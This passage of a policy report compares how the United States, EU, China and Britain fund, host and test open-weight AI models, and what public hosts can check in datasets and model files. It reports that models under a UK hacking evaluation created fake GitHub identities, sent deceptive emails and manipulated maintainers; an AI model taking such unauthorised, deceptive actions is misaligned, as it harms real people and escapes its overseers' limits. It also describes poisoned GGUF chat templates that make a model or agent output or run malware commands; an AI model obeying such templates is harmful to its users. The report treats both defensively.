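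But counting operations is a crude way to find risky models. Apertus 1.5, with 70 billion weights and about 17 trillion training tokens, comes to about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 70 per cent of the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the base for the R1 model that came close to the world's best in January 2025, used 37 billion of its weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list based on its abilities, number of users and other evidence. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model isn't dangerous enough to be listed.

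Fine-tuning creates another gap. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the changes use more than a third as much computation as the original training. Sensibly, this exempts almost any hospital that adapts a model to its records. But the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used only about 0.06 per cent as much text as their original training. Someone who fine-tunes the safeguards away and uploads the result would usually stay far below the threshold. Other laws may apply to that person, but the Act leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, who can't control the copies.

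### What the Commission can test and order

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether the developer is obeying the law, or if there is reason to suspect systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

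After testing, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are "requests" under the Act, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a dialogue in which the developer offers binding promises instead.

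Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so these powers don't amount to a licensing system. A recall order can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, the power to investigate before publication is more useful, because the Commission has received a notice and the developer still has the only copy.

The Act applies to a Chinese company that offers its model in Europe, and its preamble counts direct downloads as a way of putting a model on the market. It would be harder to enforce against a company with no staff, bank account or paying customers in Europe, which may not fear a European fine. If the company's model has systemic risk, it has to appoint a representative in the EU, but an uncooperative developer would ignore that duty too.

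The Commission also has to build the expertise to test models. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluating risks such as biological weapons and hacking. That is roughly a tenth of what Britain spends on UK AISI in a year, though the Commission also has its own staff. In the meantime, the Act relies heavily on developers to test their own models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to carry out these tests and calls for a safety report on each model. Meta refused to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do.

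The EU supports open models through its public supercomputers and through funding programmes separate from the AI Office, including the Digital Europe Programme, which helps pay for OpenEuroLLM. But the separation is limited, because the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy oversees that programme and also contains the AI Office. If a later OpenEuroLLM model crossed the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, the same directorate would be responsible both for the project's success and for judging whether its model was safe to publish.

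### How China reviews AI services

China requires a review before release, but the review covers services, not model weights. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. The rules require any company offering the Chinese public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. In practice this covers general chatbots. The company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which checks the application and passes it to the national office. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had completed filings for 302 services.

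A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment, and a similar national standard followed in November 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks. Human reviewers then draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

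The company tests refusals separately. It needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 per cent from the second. The second set is there to stop a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss anything about Chinese history or politics. The company must also check samples of its training data and discard sources with too much illegal or harmful material.

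Officials don't rely entirely on the companies' own results. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator's staff were putting batches of questions to companies' models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. A public chatbot must pass this state evaluation before release, a condition that neither the American order nor the European Act imposes. But the evaluation mainly covers what the model tells people, so a model could score highly and still be able to build working attacks on a web browser.

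The interim rules don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. Z.ai can therefore upload weights to Hugging Face without a filing, but its Chinese chatbot needs a completed one. A company is unlikely to train separate models for the chatbot and the download, so foreign users may receive weights that the company trained partly to satisfy the Chinese regulator. That may be one reason why Kimi K2's answers agreed with more Party talking points in Chinese than in English.

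State-backed laboratories do study other dangers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested leading models for hacking ability, biological knowledge and a tendency to deceive, and has published the results. It also develops and publishes its own family of open models, InternLM. It is closer than any American or British body to doing both tasks, though it can't forbid a company to release a model.

### China's support for open release

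Chinese policy favours open models more explicitly than American policy does. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan supports open-source communities that bring models, tools and datasets together, and it encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' achievements. In interviews, Linåker and colleagues found that people who cleaned data or maintained code got little recognition, a problem the university measure would address.

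Local governments provide much of the money. Several cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has city and national support, publishes models and datasets. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenDataLab, a public dataset platform. It's hard to tell how much of China's success with open weights comes from public support, because commercial companies produce the best-known Chinese models and companies that receive vouchers don't have to publish anything.

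In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's report "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". The controls would cover installing a restricted model on computers abroad, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

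The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so nobody would need permission to keep sharing GLM-5.3. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A new model isn't public before its first release, so if it fell within a restricted category, the developer would presumably need the simplified licence before uploading the weights to a website that foreigners can use. The effect depends on how officials define the categories and how quickly they answer applications, and the draft could change on both points.

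This would reverse the usual relation between access and control. An American company could keep using a restricted Chinese model as a service, sending its data through the developer's computers, but might not be able to download the weights and run them on its own computers. The House chairmen would probably consider that the worse outcome. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported in "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

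An export licence would also give Chinese officials a reason to test a model before its release abroad. They could refuse a licence because the model is too good at hacking or because it is too valuable to give away, and a foreign buyer could not easily learn which reason applied.

### Britain pays for computers and tests by agreement

The British government took on a clearer role in sharing models on 11 June 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced funding to give developers of open-source AI access to computing power (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). The programme could build on the country's existing public machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with more than 5,000 Nvidia processors, and researchers can apply to use it.

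Providing computing time helps with one of the main obstacles for developers outside large companies. As with NAIRR, though, it doesn't guarantee that the resulting models will be open unless the government makes openness a condition.

UK AISI does the testing. It has more money and staff than CAISI but no more legal power, and describes itself as a scientific body, not a regulator. Developers of closed models give it early access by agreement. It usually tests open-weight models only after their release, although it tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot AI's service before the weights came out.

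Some of the promises it can appeal to were made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which Britain hosted jointly with South Korea. Sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. The promise applies to both open and closed models, but each company sets its own limits and no government can penalise it for breaking them.

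Testing has also created risks of its own in Britain. During hacking evaluations in July 2026, two closed models that UK AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, and it says the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours.

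The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring, which any state evaluator needs when it tests agents with their safeguards off. Evaluators who have a model's weights can also run it on computers with no outside connection, which is harder with a closed model that runs on its developer's servers. But they then couldn't see how the model behaves on the real internet, so they would need a convincing simulation.

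The British government has no general power to stop a developer from publishing weights, but ministers have been willing to ban models built for a single criminal purpose. In February 2025 they introduced a bill to make it an offence to possess, create or share AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Police can apply this kind of offence to an open model without measuring its general abilities. It wouldn't cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, because the same model also helps people repair software.

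The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology oversees both the June programme and UK AISI. A minister who has announced that Britain should lead in open-source AI could therefore hear from the department's own testers that a British open model is dangerous. The June programme is too recent for this to have happened, and the testers' best-known work so far has been on foreign companies' models.

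The table sets out the four arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| | United States | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds open models? | The National Science Foundation, mainly through grants and NAIRR | The Digital Europe Programme, public supercomputers and member states | National and city governments, partly through state-backed laboratories | The science and technology department, through computing time |
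| Who hosts models and data? | NAIRR for approved researchers; otherwise mostly private platforms | Mostly private platforms, with some public data services | State-backed platforms such as OpenDataLab, and private ones | Mostly private platforms |
| Who tests? | CAISI; security agencies also review closed models before release | Developers first; the Commission can check | Companies, under the internet regulator's supervision | UK AISI |
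| Are open models treated differently? | Yes, the review before release leaves them out | Yes, they have fewer duties, unless they pose systemic risk | Yes, weights alone need no filing, and the draft export rules offer simpler licensing | No separate legal regime |
| Can the state block a release? | It has no general licensing system, but officials have made one company suspend access to a closed model | It gives no advance approval, but the Commission can order a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes for public chatbots in China; possibly for restricted weights going abroad, if the draft takes effect | It has no general power to do so |

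## What must a public body check before it funds or hosts a release?

A government that leaves capability testing to CAISI, UK AISI or private laboratories must still check what it funds and hosts. If the US National Science Foundation paid for a dataset that included stolen medical records, or India's AIKosh offered a model file containing a virus, the public body would share responsibility for the harm.

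Checks on files and data can find problems such as illegal pictures in a dataset or a malicious program in a model file, however weak or capable the model is. They don't measure what the model can do, so a clean, properly licensed file can still contain a model that builds working attacks on a browser. Somebody has to run the model to judge its capabilities, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

A funder can write requirements into the grant before anyone collects data. A host usually sees only the finished upload, but it can refuse the files or take them down later. The table lists the main checks.

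| What to check | Who can do it | How far software can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Images of child abuse | The dataset's developer, with lists from child-protection organisations | Almost entirely for known images, poorly for new ones |
| Personal data | The developer and a data-protection officer | Well for email addresses and account numbers, poorly for facts about a named person |
| Copyright | The developer and a lawyer | Software can read websites' refusals but can't settle whether a use is lawful |
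| Licences | The host's staff | Software can compare licence texts but can't prove that the uploader has the rights |
| Harmful code | The host's engineers | Mostly, if the host accepts only safer file formats |
| Dangerous capabilities | A specialist evaluator, sometimes with a security clearance | Software can run and mark many tests, but people have to choose them and interpret the results |

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

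LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in 2022, a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions. Parts of it were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The list contained no pictures, so anyone training on them had to download them from the original websites. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material, but its lead engineer had warned a researcher in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

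In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the list linked to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images. An ordinary fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so he also used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can recognise a picture after small changes. To find abuse images that were not already known, he searched for pictures similar to the matches and used programs that classify images.

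The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers reported matches to the American clearing house for child abuse material without viewing the images, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outsiders confirmed 1,008. That is about one suspected case in every 1.8 million entries. An official who inspected 10,000 entries at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding one, so a public body can't rely on spot checks to find such images.

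LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December. After speaking to Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such data. It urged people with copies to delete or clean them but could not force them to. LAION (2024) complained that it had first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. A public host could avoid some of that delay by giving researchers a confidential address for reporting problems and promising a quick response.

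Withdrawing the list didn't change models already trained on it. Thiel advised hosting platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion (Fortune, 2023). Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face many months later, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then many people had their own copies.

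To clean the dataset, LAION obtained 14 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and about 3,100 from Thiel. LAION had already fingerprinted its own pictures in early 2023 for a study of how attackers might tamper with training data, so it could compare the fingerprints without opening any suspicious links. It found 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008, and thinks most of the others no longer worked. It also removed any links that matched 399 reported by Human Rights Watch as possibly revealing private information about children, although many revealed nothing sensitive.

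LAION then deleted about 65 million more entries, about 1 per cent of the total, because a classifier had rated the picture as very likely unsafe and the text contained suspicious words. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, along with a stricter version that leaves out 176 million entries. Researchers must state where they work and accept conditions before downloading either version. The large deletion also made it safer to clean old copies, because someone with the original list can remove everything missing from the new one without learning which few thousand of the deleted links led to abuse.

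LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of suspect links, but that holds only for images that were already catalogued. The fingerprints it used also miss resized copies. The new dataset is free of known matches as of July 2024, but it may still contain abuse images. LAION concluded that filters alone aren't reliable enough and advised other developers to get fingerprint lists from child-protection organisations. A ministry can require this in a grant at little cost, but the developer should arrange access before it collects the data, since LAION's repair took eight months.

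### Privacy, copyright and licences

Personal data and copyright are harder to check because there is no list of everything that is private or protected. The Apertus team could delete email addresses and respect websites' refusals automatically, but software can't easily determine whether a sentence about somebody's illness came from a published memoir or a leaked file. Somebody also had to inspect the Human Rights Watch links to see which ones revealed anything, and LAION removed the harmless ones too as a precaution. Removing harmless material has almost no effect on a dataset of billions, but it would do more damage to a small collection in Romansh.

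Whether copying is legal also depends on who does it and why. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that LAION could legally copy a photographer's picture to build its dataset, because German law permits copying for scientific research. The ruling doesn't automatically protect a company that later trains a commercial model on the same picture. A public host should therefore record the legal basis for each dataset and the uses it covers.

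Software can quickly identify a standard licence such as Apache 2.0 from its text, but the text doesn't show whether the uploader had the right to release the model under that licence. Someone can fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence, rename it and upload it under a permissive one. The host can ask uploaders to name the original model and can investigate complaints. A funder has more control, because its contract can require the developer to list every outside model and dataset it used and to repay the grant if the list is false.

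### Programs hidden in model files

Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, offers other hosts an example of how to check for harmful files. Each time an owner changes a repository, the folder that holds a model's files, a virus scanner called ClamAV examines every file. If it finds something unsafe, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove the file, as Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to recognise dangerous code in common model formats. Hugging Face also uses scanners from several security companies, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear beside the files. Users see the most severe label that any scanner gives, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

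Much of this scanning targets pickle, an old file format that can contain instructions the computer carries out as it opens the file. A developer can sign the file digitally, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* cautions that a signature guarantees only where the file came from. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious.

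False alarms like these take up staff time. An engineer who spent 15 minutes on each of the 3,019 files labelled "caution" or "unsafe" would need almost 19 working weeks. PickleScan, one of Hugging Face's scanners, wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless files that Qin and colleagues tested it on. It looks mainly at which functions a file calls, and attackers and honest developers may call the same ones. The researchers' own tool has a language model judge how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. This is promising, but the researchers assembled the collection themselves, and attackers will adapt.

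Scanners also sometimes fail to reach a verdict. Engineers at eBay built 170 test files and ran three free scanners on them (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond F1*). ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave none for half of the 135 labelled groups of files. ModelAudit caught every malicious group but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. A public host therefore needs a rule for files that a scanner can't finish checking, since treating them as safe would let attackers in.

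The newest count of harmful files covers GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found five with malicious GGUF files, which had 2,428 downloads in total. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that about 226,000 repositories contained GGUF files. Roughly one in 45,000 of those repositories was therefore malicious.

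Two of the five files contained a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. The attacker had put it after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. A few days after the first upload, he changed the chat template, the small script that formats each conversation before it reaches the model. The new template instructed the model to begin its answers with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. The other three files had templates designed to make AI agents download and run a script. A host that scanned only the first upload would have missed the change to the template.

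Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) compared file fingerprints and found that one of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models. Hosts could share the fingerprints of files they remove, as child-protection organisations do with images. This would stop exact copies at almost no cost, though an attacker could get around it by changing the file slightly.

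Other counts are far higher because they measure different things. The security company JFrog (2026) reported 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but it includes any file that could run code, whatever its author intended. Download figures are also hard to interpret. Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reports that a fake repository that installed password-stealing software reached 244,000 downloads before its removal. The attackers probably generated some of those downloads themselves to push the repository up the rankings, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*.

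A public host can avoid much of this trouble by refusing pickle files. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only data, and its standard software rejects a file with extra bytes hidden after the weights. For GGUF files, Düzgün offers a free tool that rebuilds the file without the hidden parts and leaves the weights unchanged. Someone must still check the chat template, which Safetensors models also have, usually in a separate file. A national catalogue with a few hundred models is small enough for staff to check the templates by hand.

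### Can a host judge what a model can do?

None of these scanners can detect whether a model is good at hacking. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, so its staff have to judge what a model is for. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. Another version by the same person, also without its safeguards, stayed available to users who accepted certain conditions. That July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models that their makers had tagged as uncensored or similar.

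A rule based on a model's stated purpose is easy to evade, because the maker can delete the word "offensive" from the description without changing the weights. But a ban on every model without safeguards would also remove tools that security researchers use and thousands of small models that can do little damage. A host needs evidence of what the model can do, and getting it takes much longer than running a virus scan. CAISI spent 22 days testing GLM-5.2. At that rate, one team would need about 15 years to test the 251 models that AIKosh listed in December 2025.

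Most of those models wouldn't need such a test. A host could let through small models and ones no more capable than those already in wide use, and send only the few strongest to a specialist evaluator. It could also rely on an existing evaluation of the same weights, after checking the file's fingerprint to make sure nobody has altered it. A ministry that pays for a new frontier model can't pass this job to the website that hosts it. The ministry knows about the model months before anyone else, so it can include the cost and time of testing in the grant.

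### Opening some data and guarding the rest

A public body that finds risky material in a dataset can restrict access to that material and publish the rest. Since the 2000s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run a database called dbGaP, which holds the results of studies linking people's genes to their health. Anyone can read a study's documents and see which measurements it took. Only approved researchers can see the records of individual participants, which don't include names.

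A researcher who wants those records describes her project, and her university signs the application. A committee of government staff then checks whether the project fits what the participants agreed to, since some consented to any health research and others only to research on one disease. She must promise to keep the data secure, not to try to identify anyone and not to pass the records on. She must also report on her work and renew the approval every year.

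NIH has had to move data between open and controlled access. In 2008 scientists showed that, with a sample of someone's DNA, they could work out from a study's overall averages whether that person had taken part. NIH then required approval to see such averages, and ten years later it reopened most of them after deciding the risk was low enough. A public host should expect to make similar changes, but restricting access can't protect data that people have already copied.

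Some biologists want to apply the same idea to data that could help an AI model design a dangerous virus. In February 2026 Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" in the journal *Science*, similar to the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most biological data would stay open, with stricter controls on the small share that could teach a model what makes a virus more contagious or deadly.

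*Deep Ignorance* found that models trained without hazardous biology text resisted fine-tuning far better than ordinary ones. But the filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when somebody supplied the missing text, so filtering helps less if that text is freely available. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, but other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on published virus sequences.

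Scientists use those public sequences to track outbreaks and design vaccines, and no government can make them private again. Controls would therefore work best on new experimental results. Approval would be harder than for dbGaP, where the committee can compare a project with a signed consent form. For virus data, experts would have to guess what a future model might learn, and a slow committee could hold up scientists during an epidemic. A government would limit such delays by starting with a few kinds of new data and setting a deadline for decisions.

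Training a model on controlled data also restricts what a developer can publish. A model may reproduce parts of its training data, and in 2025 NIH told researchers not to share generative models trained on its controlled genetic records. If a ministry restricts access to a virus dataset but then funds open weights trained on it, anyone could download some of what the ministry was protecting. The decision about data access therefore has to cover models trained on the data.

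### Who should judge a model the state has paid for?

A ministry can check its own files with little risk of bias, because a file's fingerprint either matches or it doesn't. A capability test leaves more room for judgement. Suppose a ministry has spent £40 million on a model and promised to publish it in October. In September, testers find that it can break into a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. The minister would take the blame for a delay, while a hospital would suffer a later attack and might never trace it to the model. He can ask for another test or decide that one in ten is acceptable, without hiding the result.

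Congress faced a similar conflict in nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted the industry and regulated its safety until a 1974 law split the two jobs between separate agencies. Separation helps most if the agencies also have separate bosses. UK AISI doesn't train models, but the department that oversees it also runs the programme for open-source developers. Switzerland did better with Apertus 1.5. Swiss federal universities built the model and laboratories under the defence ministry did some of the testing, although the developers' side still decided to release it. A separate tester may be too cautious, because it takes the blame for a danger it misses and gets no credit for a useful model.

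Private auditors give a small country access to skills that it can't afford to keep on staff. But an auditor who depends on the ministry for next year's contract has a reason to please it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In a field experiment reported in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan had some factories' auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, though few firms have the skills and fewer have staff who can see classified material.

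Publishing criteria in advance is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Before it signs the grant, the ministry says which tests the model will face, which results would delay its release and who will decide. It can still override a bad result, but it has to explain why in public. The criteria will need updates, because by 2027 a model that anyone can download may meet a threshold that was alarming in 2025. Any change should apply only to the next model, because criteria rewritten after the ministry has seen the scores protect nobody. The ministry can't publish the questions used in weapons tests, but it can publish a rule that if the laboratory running those tests objects, the release stops until someone outside the ministry has reviewed the objection.

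## What would a workable division of labour look like?

Governments can attach conditions to grants, but most open models come from companies that don't seek them, so a government that wants to support openness and limit dangerous releases needs a plan for both. People have proposed four broad arrangements. NTIA advised the American government in 2024 to leave model weights unrestricted while it gathered evidence. Researchers in Brussels want a model's openness to depend on its risk. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, would protect companies from antitrust law if they regularly published weights. Others would let developers decide what to publish, while governments fund models, data and tests.

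Two invented models illustrate the differences. A group of universities used $20 million of public money and a public supercomputer to train the *university model*. It has 30 billion weights and is about as capable as the best downloadable models were 18 months ago. The universities plan to publish its weights, code and data.

A private developer spent $300 million on the *company model* and plans to publish the weights, but not the data, on 1 June. The model is three months behind the best closed models, but it is better at hacking than any model people can already download. It completes the whole attack on a simulated company network in four out of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for the best downloadable model.

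### Gather evidence and be ready to act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 asked for advice on open weights, and NTIA published its report in July 2024. In the chapter called NTIA's *Recommendations*, the agency concluded that there was too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions, and too little to rule them out for ever. A ban would also have cut off some of the missing evidence, because researchers learn about open models by using them. NTIA therefore recommended three steps:

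1. **Collect evidence.** The government tests models, pays for outside research and keeps an eye on closed models, which show what open ones will soon be able to do.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. They also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the capability gap.
3. **Act if necessary.** If the marginal risk of open weights substantially outweighs the marginal benefit, the government responds. It might pay for better filters against fraudulent emails, control dangerous materials, or restrict the weights themselves.

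NTIA wanted officials to prepare a file on each risk, with warning signs, thresholds and possible responses. For hacking, the warning sign might be a closed model's success rate in the simulated network, and the threshold might be success in three attempts out of ten. The response might be to delay the release of open weights by three months for any model above that level. A threshold based on model size would go out of date sooner. NTIA pointed out that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests.

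The agency favoured both sharing and testing. It recommended subsidies for open models and named NAIRR as a promising example. It also wanted the government to decide which models need testing before their weights are released, and to publish the test results where possible.

Under this plan, the universities would test their own model, NAIRR or a grant would pay, and no official would have a reason to delay it. CAISI would test the company model in April or May at the taxpayer's expense and publish most of what it found. With four successes in ten, that model crosses the threshold, but CAISI couldn't order the company to wait. NTIA suggested that existing export law or a new act of Congress might provide that power but didn't examine whether either would work, so somebody would have to settle that before 1 June.

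A fair criticism of this plan is that it is too slow. Open-weight models catch up in hacking within months, while a new federal rule usually takes more than a year. NTIA acknowledged that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open-weight model. The prepared files are meant to address this by having officials argue about the response before the dangerous model exists.

That answer depends on preparation, and the American record since 2024 is discouraging. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had required some developers to report safety test results that NTIA had counted on as evidence. CAISI still tests open-weight models and measures their lag, so much of the first two steps survives. The closest equivalent to NTIA's thresholds is the NSA's classified threshold for hacking, which the White House framework applies only to closed models. The company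 model could therefore get a government review before release only if its developer did not plan to publish the weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* had warned that poor monitoring could use a lot of public money without reducing the risk much.

### More openness for safer models

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes deciding on each model before its release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example of what happens without common standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help someone make weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had published, with few constraints, an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability. That index doesn't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody outside the two companies was responsible for finding out. One company's caution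 achieves little if another can publish a similar model without any test.

Under their proposal, bodies such as UK AISI would set risk thresholds and test methods. Developers would apply both before release and choose a level of access that the results support. Governments would enforce the standards, prepare for misuse and share secret knowledge with the evaluators, who would turn it into guidance that others can use.

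Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers could apply for permission to download it, as they do for genetic records from dbGaP. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated system that doesn't give them the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes another intermediate step, in which customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. The company sells this as a service. Some models might be too dangerous to release in any form.

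Downloads for approved researchers are the least secure of these levels. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to people it had approved, and someone posted the weights online within about two weeks. If 500 laboratories receive a model and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998<sup>500</sup>, or about 63 per cent. This level therefore suits only models whose leak a country could tolerate. For more dangerous models, a sandbox or hosted fine-tuning is safer.

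The universities would run the standard tests with money from their grant, find that their model was far below every threshold, and publish everything. Özcan and colleagues worry that publishing data and code alongside weights makes it easier to retrain a model for harm. This is a poor reason to hold back the university model's data, because anyone who wants to do harm can download a more capable model, but it is a stronger reason to hold back a collection of virus experiments.

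A public institute and a security agency would start testing the company's model in March. On 1 June the company would open a monitored service to the public and let approved defenders fine-tune the model on its computers, but it would not yet release the weights. The company would pay for this controlled access, and taxpayers would pay for the institute, which would publish a summary of its findings. The evaluators would reconsider releasing the weights once hospitals and power companies had repaired their systems, or once somebody else had published a comparable model.

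A company that disagreed with the evaluators would obey only if a law required it to. In the United States, such a law might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which some courts have extended to computer code. NTIA expected fewer legal challenges to a rule based on what a model can do, such as evading human control, than to one based on what it expresses.

Foreign models are the hardest problem for this approach. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that they will remain available whatever Washington does to American developers. If the American government held back the company model, people who wanted it might download a Chinese one instead. The paper adds that someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs expertise, a laboratory and materials, which no model can supply.

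Evaluators can deal with much of this by comparing each model with what people can already download. An American model that could do no more than GLM-5.3 would then be available to everyone, and the restrictions would affect only models ahead of all the others, which have no foreign substitute yet. The need for a laboratory doesn't do much to prevent hacking, since a criminal needs only computers.

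The president's adviser David Sacks worries that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This is a good reason not to let companies that sell closed models set the thresholds, but a public institute could still set them.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

American antitrust law can punish rivals who agree to restrict supply. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might see that as restricting supply. A lawsuit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow down AI, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

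Companies say that fear of antitrust cases stops them from cooperating on safety. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that its members hadn't discussed how to counter distillation by Chinese laboratories. Its writers helped shape a bill on the subject, so they aren't neutral. But Felstead (2025) also found that antitrust risk may deter cooperation that clearly benefits the public, and examined several ways to change the law.

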